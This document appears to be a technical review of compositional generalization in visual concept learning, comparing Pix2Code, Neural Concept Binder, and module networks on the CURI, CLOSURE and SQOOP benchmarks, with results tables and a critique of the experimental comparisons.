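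DreamCoder's results on other tasks support the search argument. Its program for sorting a list has five function calls with the learned library and 32 in the starting language. DreamCoder found the short version in under ten minutes, while Ellis and colleagues estimate that a brute-force search for the long one would take more than 10⁷² years. On text-editing problems, with ten minutes for each, it solved 3.7% before learning and 79.6% afterwards. That improvement combines the effects of the library and the network. When Ellis and colleagues removed either one in tests on drawing figures and planning block towers, DreamCoder solved no more than 60% of new tasks. With both, it solved nearly all of them.

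However, a system can have a library without benefiting from it. Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si (2024), in *Library Learning Doesn't*, examined two systems in which large language models build libraries for solving mathematics problems. The systems rarely reused stored functions, and their gains seemed to come mainly from correcting their own errors and comparing several answers. *LLM Library Learning Fails* (2025), a follow-up by the same authors on one of the systems, found no evidence that it directly reused the lemmas it had learned.

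Pix2Code reuses its functions. For example, the solution Wüst and colleagues print for "all objects are purple and all objects are spheres" contains the body of f0 twice. But their ablations compare image inputs with true object lists, so they don't show how much of Pix2Code's accuracy comes from the library and how much from the starting DSL.

### What people supply

Wüst and colleagues describe their setting as unsupervised, meaning that nobody tells Pix2Code which rule a set of scenes illustrates. People still choose the four kinds of property and the values each can take, label the objects in the extractor's 2,000 training images, and provide true object lists for training the program part. They also write the DSL, which Wüst and colleagues adapted from DreamCoder's language for lists by adding functions suited to visual concepts, such as "forall" and "count".

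The DSL therefore closely resembles the grammar behind CURI's rules, which also has "for-all", "exists", "count", "and", "or" and "not". Pix2Code is given these parts and has to discover which ones a concept uses and how they fit together. The neural baseline starts with none of them, so comparing the two on CURI measures the combined benefit of having these parts from the start and of reuse.

A program-based learner can acquire such functions itself, but this can take a lot of computation. Ellis and colleagues gave DreamCoder a handful of basic operations from the 1959 version of the programming language Lisp and 20 introductory programming exercises. DreamCoder solved all 20 and built up standard functions such as "map" and "fold" while solving them. This took about five days on 64 processors, or nearly a year of computing time on one. Ellis and colleagues recommend building in broadly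 useful functions and learning the specialised ones.

### Discovering the object symbols without labels

*Neural Concept Binder* (2024) describes a system that tries to find symbols for properties such as "purple" in unlabelled images. An existing network, SysBinder, first learns to compress and reconstruct pictures. Its code for a picture has one slot per object, each with several blocks that tend to specialise in different properties. A clustering algorithm then groups similar codes within each block and numbers the groups. For each new object, the system finds the closest stored code in each block and records that group's number. An object in a CLEVR scene becomes a list of up to 16 whole numbers. This resembles Pix2Code's format, except that no one has assigned meanings to the numbers.

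The group numbers preserve most of the information about the objects. Simple classifiers trained on 2,000 labelled examples identified size, colour, shape and material with 97.3% accuracy from the group numbers and 98.9% from SysBinder's original codes, which have 2,048 continuous values per object. With only 20 labelled examples, accuracy was higher with the group numbers (88.6%) than with the original codes (79.1%).

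A harder test uses Sudoku puzzles in which pictures of objects replace the digits. For example, every "1" might be a picture of a yellow sphere. The solver gets a few example pictures for each digit and must identify all 51 pictures in the grid, since one mistake can make the puzzle unsolvable. The table gives the percentage of puzzles solved with Neural Concept Binder's symbols and with those of a network trained on labelled properties. With the true properties, the solver completes every puzzle.

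| Properties that identify a digit | Examples per digit | Neural Concept Binder | Network trained with labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour and shape | 1 | 6.1 | 35.2 |
| Colour and shape | 10 | 63.2 | 44.4 |
| Colour, shape, size and material | 1 | 0.01 | 54.9 |
| Colour, shape, size and material | 10 | 38.2 | 77.7 |

The unlabelled symbols performed better only in the simpler puzzles with enough examples. *Neural Concept Binder* suggests that overlap between its groups helped there by reducing the effect of individual errors. The results also varied greatly between the three training runs, with a standard deviation of about 27 points in both ten-example rows.

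The groups often don't match human categories. In one model, two groups in the colour block stood for purple, and a third had no clear meaning. People can merge or delete such groups. A simulated user who deleted the uninformative ones raised the score on the hardest ten-example puzzles from 38.2% to 49.0%, although the simulation used property labels to choose which to delete. When GPT-4 gave the feedback, the score fell to 27.8%.

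*Neural Concept Binder* leaves learning the kind of higher-level concepts that Pix2Code handles to future work. Duplicate groups would make that harder. If purple objects could have either 8 or 9 as their colour number, "all objects are purple" would become "every object's colour is 8 or 9". That takes 13 symbols instead of 7 in Pix2Code's starting DSL, and f0 would no longer cover it because it tests for a single value.

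## Pix2Code against a neural network on the CURI splits

Wüst and colleagues compared Pix2Code with a prototypical network, in the same four versions that Vedantam and colleagues had used as CURI baselines. They trained both systems themselves, three times per split, and tested them on all the split's test concepts. For each split, they used the network version with the best test score, which favours the network. On colour binding, for example, the transformer scored 69.9% and the relation network 61.2%.

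### Scores from images

Pix2Code had higher class-balanced accuracy than the neural network on seven of the eight splits and lower accuracy on the counting split. Its median was 76.6%, compared with the network's 67.7%. The figures below are percentages, with differences calculated from unrounded scores.

| Split | Network | Pix2Code | Difference | Concepts for which Pix2Code found a program | Accuracy of those programs |
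|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic | 67.9 | 87.4 | +19.5 | 89 | 92.1 |
| Boolean | 67.9 | 78.9 | +11.1 | 71 | 91.1 |
| Binding (colour) | 69.9 | 79.0 | +9.1 | 78 | 87.1 |
| Binding (shape) | 66.4 | 74.4 | +8.0 | 66 | 87.1 |
| "Composition" | 67.6 | 74.8 | +7.2 | 68 | 86.5 |
| Complexity | 65.2 | 72.4 | +7.1 | 82 | 77.4 |
| Extrinsic | 72.6 | 78.3 | +5.8 | 74 | 88.2 |
| Counting | 62.2 | 55.5 | −6.7 | 34 | 65.7 |

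Pix2Code found a program for a median of 73% of the test concepts. Wüst and colleagues count the rest as 50%, as if it had guessed, because the network always gives an answer. On the Boolean split, Pix2Code found programs for 70.7% of the concepts, and those programs were 91.1% accurate. Its score is therefore

0.707 × 91.1 + 0.293 × 50 ≈ 79

The accuracy of the programs alone is not comparable with the network's, although it is far higher. It covers only the concepts for which the search succeeds, which are probably easier than the rest, whereas the network's accuracy covers all the concepts.

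Pix2Code can fail by finding no program or by finding a wrong one. On shape binding, it found programs for only two thirds of the concepts, but those programs were 87% accurate. On the complexity split, which tests longer rules, it found programs for 82% of the concepts, but the programs were only 77% accurate. A short rule can fit all the support scenes for a long rule, and the search usually reaches the short one first.

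The number of programs also varied a lot between training runs. On a split that Wüst and colleagues call "iid", Pix2Code found programs for 59%, 64% and 84% of the test concepts in its three runs. Yet its overall score had a standard deviation of only 1.2 points, so the extra programs in the 84% run were probably not much better than guesses.

The "Composition" split is almost certainly CURI's Concept IID split, which divides the concepts at random, though its name sounds like that of a held-out split. Wüst and colleagues explain what each of the other seven splits withholds, but not this one. The code from Facebook Research also has nine splits, seven of which clearly match a split in the CURI paper. The remaining two, "Comp" and "IID", must be Concept IID and Instance IID in some order. "Comp" is probably Concept IID, because "Composition" has 2,402 test concepts while the "iid" split has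 8,389. That is more than half of all the concepts in CURI, as one would expect if any concept can appear in the test.

If that is right, the "iid" split allows the same concepts in training and testing. This hardly matters for Pix2Code, because it trained on 100 concepts per split and at most 1.2% of the "iid" test concepts could have been among them. Both splits can therefore serve as random splits for comparison. On "iid", Pix2Code scored 71.5% from images and the network 66.7%.

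### Scores from true object lists

Wüst and colleagues repeated the comparison with schema input to separate perception from rule learning. The network improved relative to Pix2Code on every split and overtook it on the complexity split.

| Split | Network, object lists | Pix2Code, object lists | Difference, object lists | Difference, images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic | 78.2 | 87.5 | +9.3 | +19.5 |
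| Boolean | 75.7 | 80.5 | +4.8 | +11.1 |
| Binding (colour) | 78.4 | 80.6 | +2.2 | +9.1 |
| Binding (shape) | 72.6 | 78.8 | +6.2 | +8.0 |
| "Composition" | 74.1 | 77.2 | +3.1 | +7.2 |
| Complexity | 75.1 | 74.2 | −0.9 | +7.1 |
| Extrinsic | 77.0 | 78.7 | +1.7 | +5.8 |
| Counting | 70.6 | 58.3 | −12.2 | −6.7 |

When both systems received accurate object lists instead of images, Pix2Code's mean advantage over the network fell from 7.6 points to 1.8. The counting split has only 47 test concepts and lowers both averages, but the advantage still fell from 9.7 points to 3.8 without it. The network gained 7.7 points on average from the accurate lists, while Pix2Code gained only 1.9 because its extractor already produced nearly accurate ones. Most of Pix2Code's advantage on images therefore came from better perception.

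The effect is even larger on RelKP, a dataset that Wüst and colleagues built from flat drawings of triangles, squares and circles. Its rules include "there are two pairs of objects with the same shape". On a random split, Pix2Code scored 30 points higher than the network when both worked from images (90.1% against 59.7%), but had no advantage when both worked from object lists (91.0% against 91.4%).

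Recombination could still account for some of Pix2Code's remaining advantage on CURI. The intrinsic, Boolean, extrinsic and counting splits withhold combinations of familiar parts. With object lists, Pix2Code's advantage on these four averages 0.9 points, compared with 3.1 on "Composition" and 0.4 on "iid". Its results range from 9.3 points ahead on the intrinsic split to 12.2 behind on counting, and without counting the average advantage is 5.3 points. The advantage on the two binding splits probably has a different source, since Pix2Code's DSL contains the numbers for purple, cyan, yellow and cylinder from the start.

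### Does the network need a separate representation for each combination?

Wüst and colleagues suggest that the network falls behind because it has to learn a separate representation for every new composition, whereas Pix2Code can combine pieces it already has. The network does use a separate pair of averages for each concept, but it calculates them directly from the support set without changing its weights, for training and new concepts alike. The explanation works only if the network's codes for scenes suit the rules it trained on and fit new combinations badly.

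This is probably not the main problem, because most of Pix2Code's advantage disappeared with the switch to object lists, even though the network still represents each concept as two averages.

On average, the network did about as well on the held-out splits as on the random ones, although it should also have done worse on them. From images, it averaged 67.4% over the seven held-out splits, against 66.7% on "iid" and 67.6% on "Composition". From object lists, it averaged 75.3%, against 73.7% and 74.1%. Counting was the only held-out split where it scored more than three points below both random splits.

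Vedantam and colleagues also tested some of their baseline networks on the same concepts as in training and others on new ones. The relation network was about equally accurate on the familiar concepts and on a random selection of new ones, whether the input was images or schemas. A network that had to learn each rule separately should have done much better on the familiar ones.

Comparing held-out and random splits is less informative for the network that Wüst and colleagues trained, because it was only about 17 points better than guessing on images. It had barely learned the familiar rules, so its accuracy had little room to fall on unfamiliar combinations. Vedantam and colleagues trained their networks for much longer, and their image relation network scored lower than on the random split by about three points on the intrinsic and Boolean splits and ten on counting. Withholding combinations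 seems to harm a well-trained network, but on the intrinsic and Boolean splits the harm is far smaller than Pix2Code's leads of 19.5 and 11.1 points.

### Training time and training data

Wüst and colleagues trained the network for 1,000 steps, whereas Vedantam and colleagues used a million. If they also used eight episodes per step, as Vedantam and colleagues did for images, the network saw 8,000 episodes instead of 8 million. It started from random weights and had to learn both to recognise objects and to judge rules in those 1,000 steps.

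This shortage of training probably explains much of the network's difficulty with images. After a million steps, the relation network of Vedantam and colleagues averaged 83.4% from images and 84.1% from schemas over CURI's nine splits. After 1,000 steps, the gap between images and schemas was nearly eight points. Part of that gap may also come from training the schema network on more episodes per step. Vedantam and colleagues used 64 episodes per step for schemas, eight times as many as for images, and Wüst and colleagues say they kept the same settings.

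Fully trained networks also have higher published scores than Pix2Code. Vedantam and colleagues' image transformer averaged 83.2% over the eight splits in the tables above (treating "Composition" as Concept IID), while Pix2Code averaged 75.1%. The transformer scored higher on six splits, including counting (75.6% against 55.5%) and extrinsic (91.2% against 78.3%). Pix2Code scored slightly higher on intrinsic (87.4% against 86.2%) and colour binding (79.0% against 75.8%).

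These figures come from different tests, so they don't establish which system is better. Vedantam and colleagues favored short rules when drawing test episodes, whereas Wüst and colleagues averaged over the test concepts, which gives long rules more weight. The transformer also trained on far more concepts. Wüst and colleagues selected 100 per split to save computation, and they describe this as part of the data, which suggests their network trained on the same 100. A network may need many more rules than that to learn codes that suit rules in general. Pix2Code starts with "forall", "and" and "count", so it has less to learn from the training rules.

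However, the network had more labelled data. It trained on the labels of both the support and query scenes, 50 per episode, while Pix2Code used only the 25 support labels. At eight episodes per step, 1,000 steps involve up to 400,000 labelled scenes, including repeats. One support set for each of Pix2Code's 100 training concepts gives 2,500 labelled scenes.

But Pix2Code also had labels that the network did not. Its pretrained extractor learned from 2,000 computer-drawn images and the size, colour, shape and material of every object in them, which the drawing program records automatically. With about six objects per image, that is roughly 48,000 property labels. The network learned about objects only from labels for whether a whole scene obeyed a rule.

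Pix2Code also used more computing time, 13.5 hours on the "iid" split against 18 minutes for the network. Wüst and colleagues present this as a trade-off for better generalization and readable programs. At the same speed, the network could have trained for about 44,000 steps in 13.5 hours. They don't report results for a network trained that long, or for one that receives its object lists from Pix2Code's extractor. Either result would help show how much of Pix2Code's advantage comes from the programs themselves.

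### Scenes with more objects

Wüst and colleagues also tested whether a concept learned from CURI's scenes, which have at most five objects, still works in larger ones. They chose two rules, "all objects are cubes" and "all objects are metal and at least one is grey", and used one original CURI support set for each. They then made new query scenes with five, eight or ten objects, 100 positive and 100 negative for each scene size. The negatives for the first rule had one sphere or cylinder among the cubes, and those for the second had one rubber object among the metal ones.

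Both systems received true object lists, so perception errors did not affect their scores. Wüst and colleagues retrained the network to accept up to ten objects, and it then scored 74.5% on the "iid" split, about the same as Pix2Code's 74.2%. The two systems' scores differed widely on the new scenes.

| Query scenes | Network, "all cubes" | Pix2Code, "all cubes" | Network, "all metal, one grey" | Pix2Code, "all metal, one grey" |
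|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CURI scenes | 77.2 | 100 | 60.0 | 96.9 |
| 5 objects | 70.3 | 100 | 52.5 | 100 |
| 8 objects | 57.8 | 100 | 52.2 | 89.0 |
| 10 objects | 56.0 | 100 | 54.2 | 89.2 |

The network's decline on "all objects are cubes" is the clearest evidence that it does worse on larger scenes. Its accuracy fell from 70.3% with five objects to 56.0% with ten, not far above guessing. The second rule is weak evidence about scene size, because the network was already close to guessing with five objects, a number it had seen in training. The evidence therefore comes mainly from one rule and one support set, with standard deviations of five to seven points between runs.

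The decline may come from the network's design. This version used a transformer, which in Vedantam and colleagues' design represents a scene partly by the sum and mean of its object codes. With ten objects, the sum can fall outside the range seen in training, and a single sphere changes the mean half as much as it would among five objects. Pix2Code avoids the problem because "forall" checks objects one at a time, which requires no new combination of concepts.

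A program can still go wrong in larger scenes if it expresses the wrong rule. In one of Pix2Code's three runs, the program for "all objects are metal and at least one is grey" fitted the support scenes but was not equivalent to the intended rule. The other two runs found a perfect program, so the averages imply that the third run's program scored about 91% on CURI's original scenes, 100% on scenes with five objects and 67% on scenes with eight or ten.

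### Programs that fit for the wrong reason

A program can get a perfect score on a CURI task and still be wrong. One of the benchmark's rules requires three blue objects besides some other object of any colour. Wüst and colleagues found that Pix2Code's program for this rule means "more than two objects are blue". A scene with three blue objects and nothing else fits the program but not the intended rule. None of the task's negative examples was such a scene, and the program scored 100% on the test scenes. A person can notice the mistake by reading the program, without finding a scene that exposes it.

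Wüst and colleagues also designed a misleading task. The intended rule was "all objects are metal and there is a cube", but they made every object in the positive support scenes cyan. Objects in the query scenes could be any colour. The researchers trained Pix2Code on eight CURI rules, four of which mentioned a colour, and then gave it the misleading task. Pix2Code and the network both had low accuracy on the query scenes, although Pix2Code's was slightly higher.

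Choosing colour here is a reasonable mistake. "All objects are cyan" is shorter than the intended rule, so any learner that prefers short rules will favour it if it fits the examples. Recombining concepts better would not prevent this, since nothing in the support set shows that colour is irrelevant.

A person who knows this can correct Pix2Code by removing the number for cyan, the number that selects colour from an object's list, and every library function that uses them. Wüst and colleagues first gave every property value its own number, because in the original coding the same number can stand for several things. For example, 7 means cyan but also selects material from an object's list. After the removal and some further training of the code model, Pix2Code scored 100% on the query scenes. However, the revised system can no longer learn rules about colour.

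### Counting and its repair

Pix2Code scored low on counting because its search often found no program, which was scored at 50%, and because many of the programs it did find expressed the wrong rule. From images, it found programs for an average of 16 of the 47 test concepts, and these were only 65.7% accurate. If it had found equally accurate programs for all 47, it would have been just ahead of the network's 62.2%. From object lists, it would still have been slightly behind, with 69.2% against 70.6%.

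A small test on photographs from MS COCO, a collection of images with labelled objects, produced a similar pattern. Wüst and colleagues gave Pix2Code 25 example images for each of seven rules and tested the resulting programs on 100 more. Pix2Code was 89% to 93% accurate on four rules that required no counting, such as "there is a dog or a cat", and 68% accurate on "there are three people". It found no program for "there are two dogs" or "there is a book or a teddy bear". The test held out no combinations, so it is evidence about counting and not about compositional generalization.

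To repair the counting split, Wüst and colleagues wrote four functions and added them to the trained library. Each function counts how many objects have a given value of one property. The one for colour is roughly

`count_colour(value, scene) = count of value in the list of all colours in scene`

They then trained the system for one more round, and its accuracy on the counting split rose to nearly 90%.

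The four functions add nothing that Pix2Code could not already express, because they consist entirely of "count", "map", "index" and numbers from its DSL. They do make the programs shorter. "Exactly three objects are grey" takes nine symbols in the starting DSL, but only five with the new function:

`count_colour(grey, scene) = 3`

If ten symbols from the starting DSL could fit at each point, there would be 10⁹ possible programs of nine symbols. Adding the four new functions would raise the options at each point to 14, giving 14⁵, or about 540,000, possible programs of five symbols. The search would then be about 1,900 times smaller.

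This result is the most direct evidence in the Pix2Code experiments that a stored function can help with new combinations. But people chose the functions after seeing which split Pix2Code had failed on, and they gave the network no comparable help. The result also shows that Pix2Code failed to build the library it needed from its training tasks.

Pix2Code may be able to do so under other conditions. Wüst and colleagues print a program for "there are three grey objects" that scored 100% on its test scenes and appears to contain a stored function that counts colours in the same way as the handwritten one. The counting split leaves some counting rules in the training set, but a random sample of 100 concepts may include very few of them. If Pix2Code's early searches don't solve several of those rules, it has no repeated counting fragment to add to the library.

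## CLOSURE: neural modules tested in new arrangements

The functions in a neural module network are small trained networks, so unlike Pix2Code's handwritten "forall" and "count", they may work only in the arrangements included in training. *CLOSURE* (Bahdanau, de Vries and colleagues, 2019) tested whether such modules keep working in new arrangements. It used CLEVR's task, visual question answering, in which a system gives a short answer to a question about an image.

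### A known phrase in a new place

CLEVR supplies about 700,000 training questions about its computer-drawn scenes, each with a program that computes the answer. CLOSURE takes phrases like "the same size as" from these questions and puts them where CLEVR never does. One question of this kind is "There is another metal thing that is the same size as the purple sphere; does it have the same colour as the cylinder?" Its program is roughly

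`equal_colour(colour(metal(same_size(sphere(purple(scene))))), colour(cylinder(scene)))`

Suppose the scene contains a large purple rubber sphere, a large blue metal cube, a large yellow rubber cube, a small red metal cube and a small blue rubber cylinder. The modules run from the inside out, so "purple" and "sphere" first narrow the scene to the sphere. "Same_size" then returns the other large objects, the blue and yellow cubes, and "metal" keeps only the blue one. The other branch finds the cylinder, which is also blue, so the answer is "yes".

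Both "same_size" and "equal_colour" appear in CLEVR's training programs, but never in the same program. CLEVR questions that compare two objects identify them by their properties or their position, as in "the cube left of the sphere", and never by what they have in common with another object.

CLOSURE has seven tests, each with 3,600 questions. In their names, "mat" stands for a matching phrase ("the same size as") and "spa" for a spatial one ("left of"). The examples below are slightly shortened.

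| Test | Example |
|---|---|
| embed_spa_mat | Is there a cube the same colour as the sphere left of the cylinder? |
| embed_mat_spa | Is there a cube behind the sphere that is the same colour as the cylinder? |
| compare_mat | There is another metal thing the same size as the sphere; is it the same colour as the cylinder? |
| compare_mat_spa | There is another metal thing the same size as the sphere; is it the same colour as the cylinder behind the cube? |
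| or_mat | How many things are spheres or cubes the same size as the cylinder? |
| or_mat_spa | How many things are spheres behind the cube or cylinders the same size as the red sphere? |
| and_mat_spa | What colour is the thing left of the cylinder and the same size as the cube? |

The images are of the same kind as in training, so only the questions are new. For each test, Bahdanau and colleagues also measured accuracy on the closest CLEVR questions, which use a spatial phrase where the CLOSURE questions use a phrase about matching properties.

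Chance accuracy differs between the tests. The "embed" and "compare" questions need a yes or no, so a guess is right about half the time. The answers to the "or" questions are 1, 2 and 3 in equal numbers, so guessing scores 33%. The and_mat_spa questions ask for one of eight colours, three shapes, two sizes or two materials, so guessing scores about 36% if the four properties come up equally often.

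### How the systems produce an answer

FiLM uses no program. One network reads the question and produces a multiplier γ and an offset β for each feature in a second network, which processes the image. Each block of the image network computes

output = ReLU(input + γ × h + β)

where *h* is the result of the block's own filters and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The question therefore strengthens some image features and weakens others, but no part of the network has the job of finding objects of the same size.

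MAC has no program either, but it works in steps, 12 by default. At each step it gives more weight to some of the question's words, uses them to select information from the image, and updates a memory. It could in principle learn to handle "purple sphere" at one step and "same size" at the next.

Like Pix2Code, NS-VQA separates perception from rules. A scene parser turns the image into a list of objects and their properties. A program generator, a network of the type used for translation, turns the question into a program. Ordinary code then runs the program on the list. Only the generator has to handle the new questions, since the scenes are familiar and the code works for any valid program.

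Neural module networks also follow a program, but they have to learn what its functions do. Early versions used a language parser to decide how to connect the modules. *Learning to Reason* (2017) replaced the parser with a network that predicts the connections from the question. For the example above, the system connects a "purple" module to a "sphere" module, that one to a "same_size" module, and so on, and a classifier converts the last output into an answer. Training adjusts all the modules together to produce correct answers, but it doesn't check that each module does what its name says, so the "same_size" module can learn anything that works in the programs where it appears.

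Bahdanau and colleagues compared two kinds of module, which differ in what they pass on. A tensor module, a design from 2017, outputs a grid with a list of numbers for every location in the image. Only the module at the start of each branch sees the image itself. A vector module, which Bahdanau and colleagues designed for this study, outputs a single list of numbers and always sees the image. If *x* is the grid of image features, one block of a vector module computes

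h₁ = ReLU(U₁ ∗ (γ₁x + β₁))

h₂ = ReLU(U₂ ∗ (γ₂h₁ + β₂) + x)

output = the largest value of each feature in h₂ over all locations

All the modules share the filters U₁ and U₂, which slide over the image (the operation ∗). The modules differ only in their multipliers and offsets, which each module calculates from its name and from the outputs of the modules before it.

### The scores

The table gives average accuracy in per cent over 5 or 10 training runs. "Own program" means the system's generator wrote the program, and "correct program" means the researchers supplied it.

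| Test | FiLM | MAC | NS-VQA | Vector modules, own program | Tensor modules, correct program | Vector modules, correct program |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| embed_spa_mat | 93.4 | 99.0 | 98.3 | 97.2 | 98.1 | 98.5 |
| embed_mat_spa | 62.0 | 76.8 | 97.3 | 97.3 | 79.3 | 98.7 |
| compare_mat | 66.2 | 65.3 | 96.1 | 95.3 | 90.7 | 98.5 |
| compare_mat_spa | 65.8 | 66.2 | 95.4 | 94.4 | 91.2 | 98.4 |
| or_mat | 34.4 | 75.2 | 69.5 | 64.9 | 44.8 | 91.5 |
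| or_mat_spa | 35.2 | 70.4 | 50.4 | 47.4 | 47.9 | 88.6 |
| and_mat_spa | 41.4 | 63.7 | 33.3 | 32.5 | 64.9 | 86.3 |
| Mean of the seven | 56.9 | 73.8 | 77.2 | 75.6 | 73.8 | 94.4 |

All these systems answer at least 97% of ordinary CLEVR questions correctly. On CLOSURE, FiLM did no better than guessing on the two "or" tests, and NS-VQA did no better than guessing on and_mat_spa. Tensor modules given the correct program averaged 73.8%, the same as MAC, which had no program.

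MAC scored higher than NS-VQA on the three tests with "and" or "or", and much lower on embed_mat_spa and the two comparison tests. Its lead on or_mat is uncertain because NS-VQA's score there had a standard deviation of 28 points between runs, and the MAC in the table is a reimplementation. Bahdanau and colleagues ran the original MAC code, which scored 57.8% on or_mat, below NS-VQA, and 77.1% on and_mat_spa, above the reimplementation. MAC's lead on and_mat_spa is therefore more secure.

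### Modules that work only with familiar neighbours

Tensor modules scored 94.4% on the CLEVR questions closest to or_mat and 44.8% on or_mat itself. They had the correct program both times, so the modules themselves must have failed. In the program for "spheres or cubes the same size as the cylinder", a "union" module merges the spheres with the matching cubes. During training, "union" never received input from a branch that contained "same_size".

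Bahdanau and colleagues suspected that tensor modules pass on too much information. A tensor module outputs a list of numbers for every location, so it could encode its result in a way that only the modules that usually follow it can use. Vector modules output a single short list, which leaves less room for this. With the correct program, they scored 91.5% on or_mat, close to the 92.7% they reached on the nearest CLEVR questions. They matched their CLEVR scores on almost all the tests, but on and_mat_spa they scored 86.3% against 98.1%.

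Vector modules differ from tensor modules in three ways: they output a list instead of a grid, receive the image directly, and share filters. To find out which difference mattered, Bahdanau and colleagues built two intermediate designs. One gave every tensor module the image. The other also used shared filters but still output a grid. Neither scored as well on CLOSURE as it did on CLEVR, which suggests that reducing the grid to a list is a key cause of the vector modules' improvement. The comparison is imperfect because the design with shared filters also scored lower on ordinary CLEVR questions (94.8% against 98%).

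The drawback of reducing the grid to a list is that it discards the locations. Vani, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Iterated learning for emergent systematicity in VQA*, found that vector modules did very poorly on questions about small images of coloured shapes. They think the modules need to pass each other exact locations for this task. A hybrid with the grid output and module-specific multipliers did far better on it, but no better than vector modules on CLEVR.

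### The SQOOP study and its perfect scores

An earlier study, *Systematic Generalization* (Bahdanau, Murty and colleagues, 2018), had made module networks look much more reliable. It introduced SQOOP, a set of yes-or-no questions such as "Is there an A left of a B?" Each image contains five randomly placed letters and digits. The 36 characters and four relations (left of, right of, above and below) allow 36 × 35 × 4 = 5,040 questions.

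The training set limits which characters occur together in a question. In the hardest version, each left-hand character is paired with only one right-hand character, so "A" might appear on the left only with "B" on the right. That leaves 36 × 4 = 144 training questions and 4,896 new ones for the test. The training set still has a million examples, about 7,000 images for each question.

The module networks in this study have three modules, one for each character and one for the relation. They differ in how the modules connect:

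| Layout | Connections | Result in the hardest version |
|---|---|---|
| Tree | The two character modules look at the image separately and pass their results to the relation module | Almost no errors |
| Chain | The image goes to the first character module, whose output goes to the second, whose output goes to the relation module | Barely better than guessing |
| Chain with shortcuts | As in the chain, but every module also receives the image | Similar to FiLM and MAC |

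In the hardest version, FiLM's error rate was 34.7% and MAC's was 13.7%. MAC's runs varied widely around that average, and 3 of the 15 had an error rate of only about 0.5%. In those runs, MAC had learned to use one step for each of the two characters, much as the tree does by design.

The chain network learned the task easily when training covered all the questions, so it had enough capacity. It probably struggled with new questions because its second character module receives its input from the first. If "A" appears only with "B" in training, the second module can learn to handle "B" after "A" and nothing else. Five chain networks with different random starts hardly agreed on the answers to new questions, which suggests that training did not determine those answers.

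Arranging the modules in a tree helps only if someone chooses the tree or the system finds it. In one experiment, the network could learn whether to use a tree or a chain. When it began with a 10% probability of using the tree, it usually stayed with the chain, and in the hardest version its error rate was 32% or 48%, depending on the type of module. Another experiment fixed the tree but let each module learn which words to respond to. The average error rate was 27% when the training questions paired each character with only one other. With two partners per character, 9 of 10 runs were almost perfect, so a small increase in the variety of the training questions provided much of the benefit of the built-in structure.

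### Why the two studies disagree

Some of the tree networks that scored perfectly on SQOOP used tensor modules, the kind that failed on CLOSURE even with the correct program. Bahdanau and colleagues left the reason for this difference as an open question in *CLOSURE*. One likely reason is that all SQOOP questions have the same layout, so the words change but a character module always passes its output to a relation module, whereas CLOSURE questions connect modules in new ways.

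A result from D'Amario, Sasaki and Boix (2021), in *How Modular Should Neural Module Networks Be for Systematic Generalization?*, supports this explanation. They changed the vector network so that it processed the image separately for each group of functions, with one set of filters for colour, one for shape and so on. This helped on tests that combined properties in new ways but used familiar layouts. On CLOSURE, their only test with new layouts, it lowered accuracy on every type of question, for example from 91.5% to 70.3% on or_mat and from 86.3% to 65.8% on and_mat_spa. D'Amario and colleagues suggest that this may be because more separate parts allow more different networks, so a new layout can be further from anything in training. They ran this only as a pilot experiment.

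D'Amario and colleagues also showed that the tree networks' success on SQOOP depended on which characters appeared together in the images. In the original images, any two characters can appear together, even if no training question mentions both. In a version with only two characters per image, where each character always appeared with the same partner, tree networks scored 84% with one type of module and 88.5% with the other, down from more than 99%. The modules had learned to find each character reliably partly because the original training images showed it alongside different characters.

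### Specialised modules

Yamada, D'Amario and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Module Networks for Systematic Generalization in Visual Question Answering*, built modules from transformer layers. These modules pass on a full set of image features, much as tensor modules do, yet they averaged 95.4% on CLOSURE when connected in the tree shape of the program, slightly above the vector modules' 94.4%. Passing a full set of features between modules therefore doesn't always prevent them from working in new arrangements, although it seems to have done so in the older design.

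Yamada and colleagues gave their modules the correct programs, but the programs alone do not explain the result. An ordinary transformer scored 57.4% with the question as input and 64.5% with the correct program. MDETR, a transformer with extensive pretraining on images and text, scored 53.3% from the question.

To see what the modules contributed, Yamada and colleagues varied how they divided CLEVR's 26 functions among them. They used a simpler version of the model that runs all the modules in sequence.

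| Division of the work | Number of modules | CLEVR | CLOSURE |
|---|---|---|---|
| One module per function | 26 | 98.0 | 90.9 |
| Similar functions share a module | 12 | 98.1 | 93.7 |
| Random functions share a module | 12 | 97.9 | 93.0 |
| Module chosen by position in the program | 12 | 92.2 | 68.4 |

In the last row, the third module always handles the third function, whatever that function is. This setup has as many modules as those in the two rows above, but scores about 25 points lower. Training a function in one program helps in another only if the function always uses the same module. Which functions share a module matters much less, since random groups did nearly as well as groups that made sense to people.

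The advantage was smaller on photographs. Yamada and colleagues wrote 200 questions with new structures for GQA, a dataset of real images. The transformer modules scored 53.7%, an ordinary transformer with the correct program 52.2%, and one with only the question 47.7%. The standard deviations were 2 to 3 points, so the modules' lead over the transformer with programs may be due to chance. Yamada and colleagues point out that GQA's programs have at most 9 steps and CLOSURE's up to 26, so a modular design has less opportunity to help on GQA.

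### A generator that writes the wrong program

Good modules help little when the program is wrong. On and_mat_spa, vector modules scored 86.3% with the correct program and 32.5% with the one their own generator produced. Using the generator's programs instead of the correct ones lowered accuracy by 41 points on or_mat_spa, 27 on or_mat and at most 4 on the other tests. NS-VQA, which used the same type of generator, had similar trouble even though the code that runs its programs makes no mistakes.

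The correct program for "What colour is the thing left of the cylinder and the same size as the cube?" finds the objects left of the cylinder, finds those the same size as the cube, and keeps the objects in both sets. In CLEVR, "and" only joins two spatial phrases, so this kind of question is new. The program generator had trained on the correct programs for all 700,000 questions, but it still gave the right program here a very low probability. The generator is an ordinary neural network that has to recombine familiar words, so dividing the system into modules had only moved the problem of composition into the generator. Nothing checks the programs it produces, whereas Pix2Code's search rejects programs that contradict its labelled scenes.

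A few examples can correct the generator. Bahdanau and colleagues continued training three systems on the CLEVR questions mixed with 36 questions from each test, 252 in all, each repeated 300 times. In one condition they supplied the correct programs for the new questions. In the other they supplied only the answers, so the generator had to try out programs and learn from those that gave the right answer.

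| Test | NS-VQA, programs supplied | NS-VQA, answers only | Vector modules, programs supplied | Vector modules, answers only | MAC, answers only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| embed_spa_mat | 100 | 100 | 98.5 | 98.4 | 99.0 |
| embed_mat_spa | 100 | 99.9 | 98.5 | 98.5 | 95.6 |
| compare_mat | 100 | 100 | 98.3 | 98.4 | 80.7 |
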